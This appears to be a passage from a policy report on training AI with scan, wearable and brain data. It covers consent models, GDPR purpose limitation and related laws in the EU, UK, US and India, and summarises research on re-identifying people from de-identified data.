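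The interviews are more informative. Most patients said they preferred the detailed form, although the paper gives the number as "most (n=7)", which would be all of them. One found it slower but "easier to revise and control", while another complained that it took time and attention. Pakianathan and colleagues call this the control-burden paradox because patients wanted both more control and less effort.

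How much control the patients wanted depended mainly on who would get the data. They trusted doctors and researchers and were happy to take shortcuts when sharing data with them. They wanted more detailed choices about sharing with insurers and policymakers. One patient called health data a "gold mine for insurance", and another said that the word "authorities" sounded like the police.

Several patients were also unsure how AI systems would use their data. One felt "powerless" about it, and some wanted the form to disclose any AI use at the beginning. Interaxon's policy had not mentioned AI use.

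This is weak evidence about how a scan company's customers would behave, because the patients were already comfortable with health technology and willing to share, and they made hypothetical choices on a prototype. Still, the results suggest that a sensible default would be to offer everyone a short form, with a separate question about AI training near the top, and let people who care about the details open a longer one.

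### Whether people can consent to unknown uses

Even a better consent form can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the scope problem. Their main examples involve generative AI. For instance, a voice actor might agree to record audiobooks, and a synthetic version of their voice could later endorse a politician. A tumour detector can't imitate the people in its training set like this. But Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that people can't foresee what a company will be able to infer from their data, and that applies just as much to scans and brain recordings.

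Companies find it especially hard to tell customers how their data will be used when it trains a foundation model. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainWave, a model that needed only five labelled examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately. A company with a similar model could add a new diagnosis years after its customers agreed to "sleep research". It couldn't have told them about the diagnosis when they agreed, because it didn't yet know it would add it.

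Critics also argue that people often lose too much by refusing. Emotiv's users lost part of the service, and some of Samsung's users thought they would lose their records. Even when people lose nothing by refusing, it may not achieve much. If 60% of a spa's customers agree to training, the company can still use the finished model on the 40% who refused. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority" in 2014, because a fairly small group that shares its data can reveal a lot about everyone else.

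Broad consent is agreement to a field of future research without knowing the particular projects. Its defenders think the scope problem is overstated. Mark Sheehan argued in *Can Broad Consent Be Informed Consent?* (2011) that people can make an informed choice to leave later decisions to someone else. A patient can knowingly let her surgeon decide what seems best during an operation, even though she can't predict what the surgeon will do. UK Biobank's volunteers made roughly this choice, and their data have been useful for research that nobody could have described in 2006.

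The law accepts some of this argument. The GDPR's recitals allow people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when the exact purpose isn't yet known, as long as the research follows recognised ethical standards. The UK put a similar rule into its main legislation in 2025. Since 2019, the US rules for federally funded research have included a form of broad consent.

But most defenders of broad consent want more than a signature. Grady and colleagues (2015) concluded that it is acceptable if someone independent approves the later projects and participants are kept informed where feasible. A company that asks for broad consent and then decides everything itself leaves out these safeguards. Google's watch users gave permission for work on new health and wellness products in general, which is so broad that it barely describes a field of research. An ethics board did review SensorFM,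 but the wording of that permission might still be too broad for health data in Europe.

Supporters of dynamic consent would instead keep asking participants for consent as new uses arise. Kaye and colleagues (2015) proposed websites or apps where participants can see how researchers use their data, receive new requests and change earlier answers. This addresses the scope problem fairly directly, because the company can ask for consent to look for Alzheimer's disease once it has decided to do so.

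The main objection is that people get tired of answering. Steinsbekk and colleagues argued in 2013 that frequent requests could make consent trivial, as people learn to click without thinking. Repeated requests can also shrink a dataset very quickly. If a company asks 100,000 customers three times and half of those remaining reply each time, it ends up with

100,000 × 0.5³ = 12,500 customers.

In the earlier pancreatic cancer example, 100,000 customers yielded about five labelled cases in the first year, and an eighth of that is less than one. The real loss might be smaller, since people who answer once are more likely to answer again, but seriously ill people may be the least likely to reply.

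Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm suggested a compromise called meta-consent, in which people choose in advance how they want companies and researchers to ask for their consent. Someone might give broad consent for university research but require a separate request for any commercial use. This is close to what the heart patients wanted, and it would spare most people most of the requests. But it depends on people choosing carefully at the start, when they know least about how their data may be used.

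Others would rely less on consent and more on regulating what companies do with the data. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) makes this case for brain data, partly to protect basic research from laws that treat all recordings alike. A ban on using brain recordings to set insurance prices, for example, would protect people who never read a privacy policy. It would also protect people who refused to share their data but whom a model can still make predictions about. But that ban alone wouldn't have stopped Interaxon from training a sleep model on recordings from customers who would have said no.

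## Whether data collected for one purpose may train a model

A company that, like Interaxon, never asked its customers about training can still argue that training is close enough to what they signed up for. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, sets a test for that argument. A controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may later use it for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one.

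The company can't get around this by describing its original purpose vaguely. WP29, the group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, wrote in a 2013 opinion that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague to count as specified purposes.

### The five compatibility factors

A controller can skip the test if the customer consents to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law allows it for reasons such as public health or national security. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider at least five things, which Bird & Bird's *Lawfulness of processing and further processing* explains for companies:

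- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the customer
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive, as health data are
- the possible consequences for the people the data describe
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The GDPR gives the factors no weights, so two careful lawyers could look at the same scans and disagree.

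The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance on reusing data in a 2022 case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi. After a technical fault, Digi copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database to fix the error. The Court held that this use could be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, because fixing such faults is closely linked to providing the service customers pay for. But Digi kept the copy for about 18 months, until an ethical hacker got into it. The Court said a company may not keep such a copy longer than the tests require.

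### Three uses of the same scans

Suppose a spa in Paris sells scans as a way to track fat and muscle. It might later want to use the scans to improve its own images or train a model to predict disease, or to license them to another developer.

If the spa used the data to improve its own images, that would probably be compatible with the original purpose. The customer paid for a picture that the spa's software reconstructs, so the purposes are closely linked, and she is unlikely to be surprised that the spa checks its software against real bodies. No other company gets her data, and the most likely consequence for her is a better picture next time. The nature of the data counts against the spa, but it could partly offset this by working on coded copies and, unlike Digi, deleting them when the work is done.

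Training a model to predict disease is much harder to justify than training one to measure muscle. Both start from a scan, but they serve different purposes, and someone who came to a spa for a sauna and a body fat percentage has little reason to expect her scan to be used to forecast cancer. The spa would also have to link the scan to her medical records to learn whether she developed the disease, and the combined data would be more sensitive than anything she provided during her visit.

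Training the model might not affect her. But if the spa ran the model on her old scan, she could learn about a disease she had never asked about, and might have to disclose it when she applied for life insurance. A promise not to do this without asking her would limit the consequences and add a safeguard, but the link between the purposes would still be weak.

Much depends on how the spa sold the scan. If it had advertised the scan as a way to look for early signs of disease, training a disease model on it would be a fairly natural next step. Advertising only body composition, as Midjourney plans to do in the United States, can keep a scanner out of the stricter rules for diagnostic devices. But in Europe it would also narrow what the company could do with the scans later.

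Licensing the scans to another developer would almost certainly fail the compatibility test. The only link to a muscle report is that the spa would make money from both. The customer chose the spa and may never have heard of the developer. Once a copy is on the developer's servers, she can't easily find out what happens to it. A strict contract would reduce the risk to her, but it wouldn't make the two purposes more closely related. A clinic would have a further problem because Recital 50 of the GDPR (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*) rules out new uses that conflict with a legal or professional duty of secrecy.

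Even if a new purpose is compatible, the spa must tell its customers about it before it starts.

### Why a compatible purpose is not enough for health data

Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, stresses that Article 6(4) is only a compatibility test, not a legal ground for using data. This often makes little difference for ordinary data, because under Recital 50 a compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. For example, a spa that records booking times to manage appointments could probably use them to predict which customers won't turn up.

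Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 in a case about a German medical service. If a woman explicitly consents to a spa scan for her muscle report, the spa can't rely on that consent to improve images for future customers unless it mentioned that purpose when she agreed, even if the two purposes are compatible. A clinic has slightly more freedom because the health care exception also covers managing health services, which might include keeping its imaging software accurate.

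The compatibility test therefore rarely helps a company that holds health data. The spa doesn't need the test if it gets new explicit consent, and the GDPR presumes that the purposes are compatible if the spa relies on the research exception. To develop software that improves its images, the spa's simplest options are to ask customers for separate consent before the first scan or to use scans of volunteers who have agreed to that purpose.

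### Whether building a commercial model is research

Under Article 5, further use of data for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the controller follows the safeguards in Article 89, such as using as little data as possible and removing names where the research allows it. Training a tumour detector on the spa's data might therefore count as compatible if the project qualified as scientific research, even if it would fail the five-factor test. The spa would still need the research exception under Article 9 and a law to support it.

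The GDPR doesn't define scientific research, though its recitals count privately funded work as research. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, took a narrower view in 2020. It said research must follow the ethical and methodological standards of its field and aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than mainly to serve private interests.

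Some model-building is research under any definition. *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology* (García-Lezana, Bobowicz et al., 2025) describes EuCanImage, a publicly funded project that set out to train cancer models on more than 20,000 cases from five EU countries. Its doctors met every two weeks for a year and a half, first to agree on the questions and then to decide which clinical facts the models needed, which came to between 8 and 39 for each question. Other researchers can request the data through the project's permanent repository.

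The spa's tumour detector is harder to classify. The spa could point out that it uses the same methods as a university, and that companies pay for many drug trials, which everyone accepts as research. Training almost any model involves the usual steps of a study, such as testing predictions on people left out of the training data. If those steps were enough to make a project research, a company could turn any product into research by measuring how well it works, and purpose limitation would mean very little for AI companies.

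Whether outsiders can check and use what the company learns seems a better criterion than who pays. A spa would have a decent case if it published its detector's accuracy, including the failures, and submitted to independent ethics review, but a weak one if it kept the model, the scans and the results to itself.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK has mostly settled this dispute in companies' favour. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. The House of Lords had voted to require that the research also be in the public interest, partly because of worries about AI companies, but the Commons removed that condition.

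The Act also put the compatibility test into a new Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which took effect in February 2026. The article keeps the five factors but adds a list of purposes that count as compatible without weighing them, including scientific research with safeguards, responses to emergencies and the detection of crime. A British spa that trained a tumour detector as genuine research wouldn't have to show any link between that purpose and muscle reports.

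Companies that relied on consent to collect the data have less freedom to reuse it. If consent was their ordinary legal ground under Article 6, Article 8A allows only a few new purposes without fresh consent, and research isn't one of them. The restriction doesn't mention explicit consent under Article 9, so a spa could probably avoid it by naming its contract with the customer as the Article 6 ground and using explicit consent only for Article 9. It seems strange for the customer's protection to depend on this choice, since she might tick the same box either way.

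In the UK, the research exception for health data still applies only if the use is in the public interest, so a spa could pass the compatibility test and not qualify for the exception.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would loosen parts of the GDPR for AI developers and researchers. The EU adopted the package's AI Act amendments separately in 2026, but the data protection changes are still a proposal.

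The package included the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes this as one of several changes meant to reduce barriers to innovation. The Commission's definition allowed research to further a commercial interest as long as it also aimed to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. That would have helped the spa, but the spa would still have had to show that its research also had the public aim.

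Governments soon dropped the definition. EDRi, which represents digital rights groups, welcomed its removal from an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), although the EU's data protection regulators had supported a common definition, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) replaced the definition with recitals. One would confirm that nobody needs to apply the five-factor test to research. Under another, research could take place in "academic, industry and other settings" if it is systematic and follows principles such as honesty and accountability. The spa's tumour detector would remain about as hard to classify as it is now.

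The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data (Loyens & Loeff, *The Digital Omnibus*). The regulators thought this unnecessary. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to allow training based on legitimate interests while giving people a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). They also want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

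EU governments have agreed only their negotiating position on changing the GDPR, although the campaign group noyb announced that they had "passed" the change. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate a common text. EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), so the package is running late. It also has opponents outside the campaign groups. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations train AI on personal data without consent.

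A scan spa would gain little even if the governments got everything they asked for, because its scans would still need an Article 9 exception. The additional exception the Commission proposed for AI development is poorly suited to data collected deliberately.

### The European Health Data Space

The GDPR mostly governs what a company may do with data it already has. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will let developers apply to use health data that other organisations hold, without asking each patient or customer. The permitted purposes are in Article 53 of the final text, which is on EUR-Lex, but older papers often cite the draft, where they were in Article 34.

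Suppose a company in Munich wants to train a liver disease model on the Paris spa's scans.

The spa would probably have to supply its scans. The duty applies to hospitals, disease registries, researchers, and companies that make health products or wellness apps. Article 51 lists the data they must make available, including medical records, genetic data, data from medical devices and "data from wellness applications". The spa's scans would almost certainly fit one of the listed categories. Article 50 exempts individuals and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. A country can extend the duty to them, and can also set stricter rules for genetic data and wellness data.

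The spa couldn't refuse to share the scans just because they were valuable. Under Article 52, holders must supply even data that contain trade secrets, unless there is a serious risk to those secrets that the authorities can't manage. The fees cover the cost of providing the data, not their market value, so a rival could train on the spa's archive for roughly that cost, even if the spa had hoped to profit from licensing it.

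The Munich company would first apply for a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. It would have to explain what it wanted to do, which data it needed and how it would prevent misuse. Article 53 allows scientific research that contributes to public health or ensures high-quality care, medicines or devices, expressly including "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". This could cover a liver disease model but not an advertising model. The company would get anonymous data unless it showed that it needed coded data, which would probably be necessary to link scans to later diagnoses.

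The authority has three months to decide on a complete application. The spa then has three months to hand over the scans, and the authority normally has two more to provide access. This adds up to 8 months, or 14 if both the authority and the spa get the longest extensions.

Under Article 73, the company would have to train its model in a secure environment and wouldn't receive a copy of the scans. Only people named in the permit can work there, and the system logs what they do. The authority checks anything they want to download and releases only non-personal data. A developer would therefore have to show that the trained model itself contained no personal data before downloading it. Article 73 has no special test for models.

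If the company noticed a significant finding about a customer's health, such as a likely tumour, it would have to tell the authority. The authority would tell the spa, which would inform the customer or her doctor as national law required. Customers can ask not to hear about such findings. The company must also publish its results within 18 months of finishing. No general rule requires a spa to do so when it trains a model on its own customers' scans.

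Article 54 bans using the data for advertising, for decisions that harm the people concerned, or to refuse them insurance or charge them more for it. It also bans using the data to make decisions about job offers or to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or products designed to be addictive. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But these bans apply only to data obtained through the Health Data Space, so they wouldn't stop an insurer from misusing scans bought elsewhere.

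Customers can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. Experience with privacy settings suggests that most won't opt out. The default for a customer's own care is the opposite. Covington's *The European Health Data Space's Implications for Wellness Applications and Medical Devices* (2024) discusses wellness apps that claim to work with medical record systems. Under Article 48, these apps may send readings to a customer's medical record only with her consent, though someone else's research project could use the same readings unless she had opted out.

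An opt-out also doesn't affect permits the authority has already issued. A permit can last ten years, and the authority can extend it once for up to ten more, so if a woman opts out the day after a permit is issued, a project might still use her scan for almost 20 years. If the spa no longer has the details that identify her, it doesn't have to collect them again to honour her opt-out. Countries may also override opt-outs for some important public health work, but only for public bodies and organisations working on their behalf.

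The rules on secondary use start on 26 March 2029, including for wellness app data. They extend to genetic data and data from research cohorts on 26 March 2031, and they do not apply in the UK.

The spa would still need its customers' explicit consent, or the research exception under the GDPR, to train on their scans outside this system. From 2029, a competitor with a permit might therefore be able to train on scans that the spa couldn't use.

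### Changing the terms after collection in the United States

US federal law has no general rule limiting the use of data to the purpose it was collected for. The closest equivalent is the FTC's view that a company can't loosen its privacy policy and apply the new terms to data it already holds unless customers expressly agree. The agency took this position in 2004 against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training could be unfair or deceptive.

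In 2023 the FTC applied the same principle to genetic data. 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, sold DNA tests that came with health and ancestry reports. In 2020 it changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with more kinds of companies, such as supermarket chains and supplement makers. The FTC alleged that the company did this without telling existing customers or asking for their consent, and called the change unfair. It also alleged that the company left nearly 2,400 health reports unprotected online and failed to make sure laboratories destroyed saliva samples as promised.

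The company agreed to pay $75,000 and to get customers' express consent before sharing their health data, including data from before the change. Because it settled, no court had to decide whether a retroactive change is unfair in itself.

This approach protects customers only against changes to the first policy. If Vitagene had clearly said from the start that it might share DNA results with supermarkets, the FTC would have had no retroactive change to complain about. Similarly, Midjourney could remain free under federal law to train AI on customers' data by mentioning that use before the first customer steps onto the platform.

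California comes closer to the European test, which matters for a spa in San Francisco. Regulations under its general privacy law require larger companies to get consent before using data for a purpose, unless customers would reasonably expect that purpose or it fits the context in which the company collected the data. Much as in Europe, the factors used to judge a purpose include the kind of data and the customer's relationship with the company. California also considers how clearly the company disclosed the purpose, so a prominent notice about training would help Midjourney more there than in Europe.

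### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no compatibility test. A company needs consent for each specified purpose unless the use is on a closed list in Section 7. The list includes medical emergencies, epidemics, court orders and some employment purposes, but not a company's legitimate interests or training a model. It also covers data that people volunteer without objecting to their use, but only for the purpose for which they provided the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) discusses the Act alongside European and American law.

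This is much easier to apply than five unweighted factors, though a spa that wants sharper images faces the same restrictions as one that wants to license its scans. A separate exemption for research matters more to developers. It applies if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the project meets government standards. Under the timetable published in November 2025, companies' main duties begin in May 2027.

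### Whether training is a different kind of use

All of these laws treat training as another way a company might use data. Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026), in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, argue that it is different in kind. Training produces a model that a company can copy, sell around the world and keep using for years, while an ordinary study of hospital records produces a finding limited by its sample and methods.

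The model also reflects the practices of the place its data came from. If one hospital treats suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, more aggressively than another, their records will have different patterns even if both keep perfect records. Rozenblit and colleagues ask who is responsible for a model trained on data from five health systems and used in 50.

Medicine had persistent, widely used models long before modern AI. The Framingham risk score, a formula for predicting heart disease, came from a study of people in one Massachusetts town. Doctors in many countries went on to use it, though when Brindle and colleagues tested it on British men in 2003, it predicted 57% more cases of heart disease than occurred. Few people would call deriving that formula a different kind of activity from other medical research. The persistence and spread of AI models therefore seem to be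 differences of degree, although a large enough difference can still justify new rules.

Foundation models raise a more serious problem for purpose limitation. The Framingham formula has one use, which the researchers could have explained to the participants. SensorFM, Google's model of watch data, could be adapted to 35 tasks, and a company could add others later. To apply the five factors, a regulator has to compare the original purpose with the new one, which is hard when the new purpose is as vague as "predicting whatever turns out to be useful". The regulator may not get another chance when the company adapts the model to a new disease, because the company can use labelled data from a small group of new people and argue that it is no longer using the original customers' data.

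The compatibility test also leaves out most of the people a model affects, because it covers only the consequences for the customers whose scans the company reuses. A detector trained on scans of wealthy spa customers in Paris might do those customers no harm but miss cancers among poorer patients in Marseille.

Rozenblit and colleagues want developers to record which populations and clinics the training data came from, to test a model at other institutions before anyone uses it there, and to monitor it as medical practice changes. They also want someone to remain accountable for the model throughout its life. A company could do all of this with scans it had no right to use, so these rules couldn't replace purpose limitation.

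## Whether removing names takes the data outside the rules

Rules on consent and purpose limitation protect people only while someone can link the data to them. If removing names broke that link, companies like Interaxon and Emotiv could ignore most of those rules. In the United States, removing a set list of details often takes the data outside the rules. In Europe, it rarely does so for the company that collected the data, but it may for another company that receives a coded copy.

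### HIPAA's two methods

HHS guidance explains two ways a hospital can de-identify data under HIPAA. The more common one, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, fingerprints and voice prints. The hospital must delete every part of a date except the year, and any place smaller than a state. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

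The alternative is Expert Determination, in which a qualified person analyses the data and documents why there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, including by combining it with other available information. This takes more work, but the hospital may be able to keep exact dates. It also suits data containing the codes that brokers use to link records. Safe Harbor allows a code only if it isn't derived from information about the patient, and brokers derive these codes from names and birth dates.

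HHS accepts that some risk of re-identification remains with either de-identification method. But HIPAA does not limit the use of data that meet the standard, so a hospital can sell them to an AI developer.

### The definition in state laws

HIPAA doesn't cover a spa that never deals with insurers, so the spa can't avoid state law just by following HIPAA's de-identification checklist. Washington's My Health My Data Act defines data as de-identified if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about an identifiable customer or link them to her or her device. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the data de-identified, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same conditions. California's general privacy law has a very similar definition.

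This is stricter than a checklist in one respect, because a company could remove all 18 identifiers and still fail if the scan could be linked to a customer. But the company makes that judgement itself, and the meaning of "reasonably" is largely untested for body scans. Both states also exempt patient data that a hospital has de-identified under HIPAA, so two identical liver scans with the same details removed could have a different legal status if one came from a hospital and the other from a spa.

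### The European test

Under the GDPR, data are personal if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology involved. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) proposed a way to apply this test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines are still a draft, and the public could comment on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

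To identify someone, in the EDPB's view, is to tell her apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently. Nobody has to learn her name. A company can treat data as anonymous if they pass three checks:

- no record contains a combination of facts that is unique to one person
- nobody can link a record to other data about the same person
- nobody can use the data to draw a meaningful conclusion about a particular person that depends on her own record

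A collection of detailed body scans would almost certainly fail the first check, since no two bodies are the same. The company can still examine whether anyone who might get the scans could actually use them to single someone out. According to the EDPB, a contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protections but doesn't count as a legal ban. The EDPB also discourages companies from assuming that nobody would want to identify their customers, since motives change and people can be identified by accident. If even one customer remains identifiable, the company must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles that customer's data separately.

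Removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for it and, with health data, an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. If a spa collected scans for muscle reports and later anonymised them for a new purpose, the GDPR would still apply to the anonymisation.

UK law uses much the same test. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, asks whether a "motivated intruder", meaning a determined and competent person without specialist skills, could identify someone.

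### EDPS v SRB: personal for one company, anonymous for another

European regulators long treated coded data as personal for everyone if anyone held the key. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that view in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code in place of the writer's name. Only the SRB could connect the codes with names. Some of the writers complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte might receive their comments.

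The Court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte. That would depend on whether Deloitte could undo the coding or identify the writers in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the Court reads that law's definitions in the same way as the GDPR's.

Suppose the Paris spa sends coded scans to an AI developer in Munich and keeps the list linking codes to customers. The scans remain personal data for the spa, which still needs an Article 9 exception to share them. The spa must also have told customers about the developer, or at least that kind of recipient, when it collected the scans. The Court held that this duty depends on whether the collector can identify people, so it applies even though the developer sees codes instead of names.

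Whether the scans are personal data for the developer depends partly on who decides how they are used. If the developer trains a model on the spa's instructions, the EDPB would treat the scans as personal for both companies. If it decides for itself what to build, it can assess the scans by whether it could identify anyone from them. It would struggle to show that it couldn't if it also held named hospital scans or could easily hire someone to do the matching. If it later passed the scans to a hospital group that could recognise its own patients, the data would be personal for the hospital group and, for that transfer, for the developer too.

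If the developer can't identify anyone, it can train on the scans without consent or an Article 9 exception of its own. A customer who asked it to delete her scan would have no GDPR right against it, and the developer wouldn't know which scan was hers. She would have to ask the spa instead, which might no longer control the developer's copy.

The European Commission wanted to write its reading of the ruling into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies were uneasy about this. The member states would instead add wording on pseudonymised data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

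### How three ordinary facts single someone out

Suppose a city has two million residents, and a scan company there releases data on 100,000 of them. It has removed the names but kept birth years, diagnoses and which of the city's 20 equal districts each customer lives in. One customer was born in 1961 and has a disease that affects one person in 2,000, the EU's threshold for a rare disease. If one resident in 80 was born in 1961, this is how many other people would match her on average:

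| Facts known | Other residents who match | Other customers who match |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1961 | 25,000 | 1,250 |
| Also lives in her district | 1,250 | 62.5 |
| Also has the disease | 0.6 | 0.03 |

There is a 97% chance that no other customer shares all three facts. If so, a colleague who knows those facts and that she had a scan could find her record and read the rest of it.

Someone who didn't know whether she had been scanned would be less certain, because the record might belong to another resident. With 0.6 other matching residents on average, the chance that it is hers is about 1/(1 + 0.6), or a little over 60%. In a similar example, the EDPB also considers whether anyone likely to see the data would know who was included. For a spa, they could know, since people go to spas with friends and post pictures.

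A hospital might be able to keep all three facts under Safe Harbor. The checklist allows birth years and diagnoses, and each district has 100,000 residents, which would be enough if the district matched a three-digit ZIP code area.

### Matching faces to MRI scans

A body scan can identify someone even if the company removes all other information about them, because bodies differ in their proportions, old fractures, implants and missing organs. But an attacker needs a named photograph, scan or recording of the same person to compare it with.

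In the best-known experiment, from 2019, a team led by Christopher Schwarz at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, took head MRIs of 84 volunteers and reconstructed their faces from the scans. The team also photographed the volunteers and used Microsoft's face recognition software to look for the scan that matched each photograph. The software's first choice was right for 83% of the volunteers, according to Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Guessing would have been right about 1% of the time.

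Microsoft later restricted access to its software, so the team tested whether free software could also match people's MRIs to their photographs. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, used MRIs and iPad photographs of 182 people. They made 81 pictures from each MRI to imitate different camera angles and lighting. The best free programs matched 58–59% of people correctly, compared with up to 98% for Microsoft's product. The restriction makes re-identification harder, but someone using free software would still identify more than half the people in a group of this size.

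In both experiments, the right scan was always in the collection. Finding the owner of an unknown scan among everyone in a city is much harder. If face recognition software wrongly accepted one stranger in 10,000, a search of 181 strangers would have about a 2% chance of producing any false match. A search of two million would produce about 200 false matches, and the attacker couldn't tell which face was the right one.

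But other facts about a person can narrow the search from a city to a small group. If the scan came with a birth year and district, the attacker from the earlier example would have to search only about 1,250 people and would expect 0.125 false matches. The small experiments are therefore more relevant to real datasets than they first appear, provided the attacker can get photographs of those 1,250 people.

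It is unclear what this means for HIPAA. The Safe Harbor checklist includes "full-face photographs and any comparable images", and Clunie and colleagues describe a workshop that discussed whether a head scan is comparable. Under HHS guidance, merely knowing about re-identification studies doesn't give a hospital "actual knowledge" that someone could identify its patients. A hospital that knew about the Mayo experiments could still argue that its scans met the Safe Harbor standard.

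Faces may not be a problem for a company like Midjourney, whose volunteers kept their heads above the water. The greater risk would come from someone who could match a scan to another they already had of the same body, such as a hospital or a competing spa. The face experiments provide little evidence about how often such a match would succeed.

### Wearable readings and brain recordings

Movement and heart readings can also distinguish people, though they look less personal than a face. Na and colleagues (2018) used activity data from a US national health survey, along with basic facts such as age and sex, to match different days from the same person. They succeeded for about 95% of 4,720 adults, although the movement readings were only 20-minute totals. Chikwetu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies of wearable sensors and found that most reported correct identification rates of 86–100%,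 sometimes from a few seconds of data. Many of those studies used small groups, and all of them needed earlier readings from the same person.

A wearable maker usually has such readings. Someone could probably use a model like Apple's, which learned to recognise data from the same wearer, to match a week of unnamed data to a named account.

Brain recordings have been tested on much smaller groups. In *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a model learned to perform an unrelated task from EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. A simple classifier then used the model's internal summaries to identify which of 15 people had produced a recording. It was right 48% of the time on sessions it hadn't seen, compared with 6.7% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the names, accuracy fell to chance, so the result almost certainly came from real differences between people. A test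 on 15 people can't show how well this would work on Interaxon's customers, but the company could compare old recordings with plenty of new ones from named accounts.

A company that shares only a foundation model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that summarize each recording, may still reveal information about the people recorded. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested three EEG foundation models and found that an attacker could use their embeddings to decode how strong a person's brain waves were at different frequencies. The decoding software worked even for people whose recordings the attacker had not used to train it. Software trained on one model's embeddings also worked on those of the other two after a simple conversion.

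The effect could be quite weak. In the test across models, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for every pair was at least 0.08 above the correlation for scrambled data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Tai, an attacker could connect an embedding with a particular person only if they already had reference recordings of her. Tai did not recover the original signals or test whether embeddings revealed diagnoses. The result is good evidence that embeddings are not automatically anonymous, but it doesn't mean that a stranger could read someone's medical history from them.

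Defences for brain data have similar limits. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) proposes a way to hide identity in one common mathematical summary of a recording. According to its ethics statement, attackers who analyse the released signal in other ways can still identify people fairly well.

### Removing faces and detail

Software can cut the face out of a head scan or replace it with an average one. In preliminary tests that Clunie and colleagues describe, four such tools reduced free face recognition software's rate of successful matches to zero. Two of them, Quickshear and Biometric_mask, greatly changed image measurements that doctors may need to plan radiotherapy. A third, mri_reface, changed them less, and the fourth, Carina, very little.

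Stronger face recognition may still identify some people from brain scans with the face removed. Schwarz's team correctly matched about 30% of people from such scans, according to *Restricted access data in the neurosciences*, though that review found no evidence that anyone could use one to find a person in a large population. A developer also can't remove the folds of the brain from a scan meant to show the brain. Those folds may identify someone if an attacker has another scan of the same person, as *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* notes.

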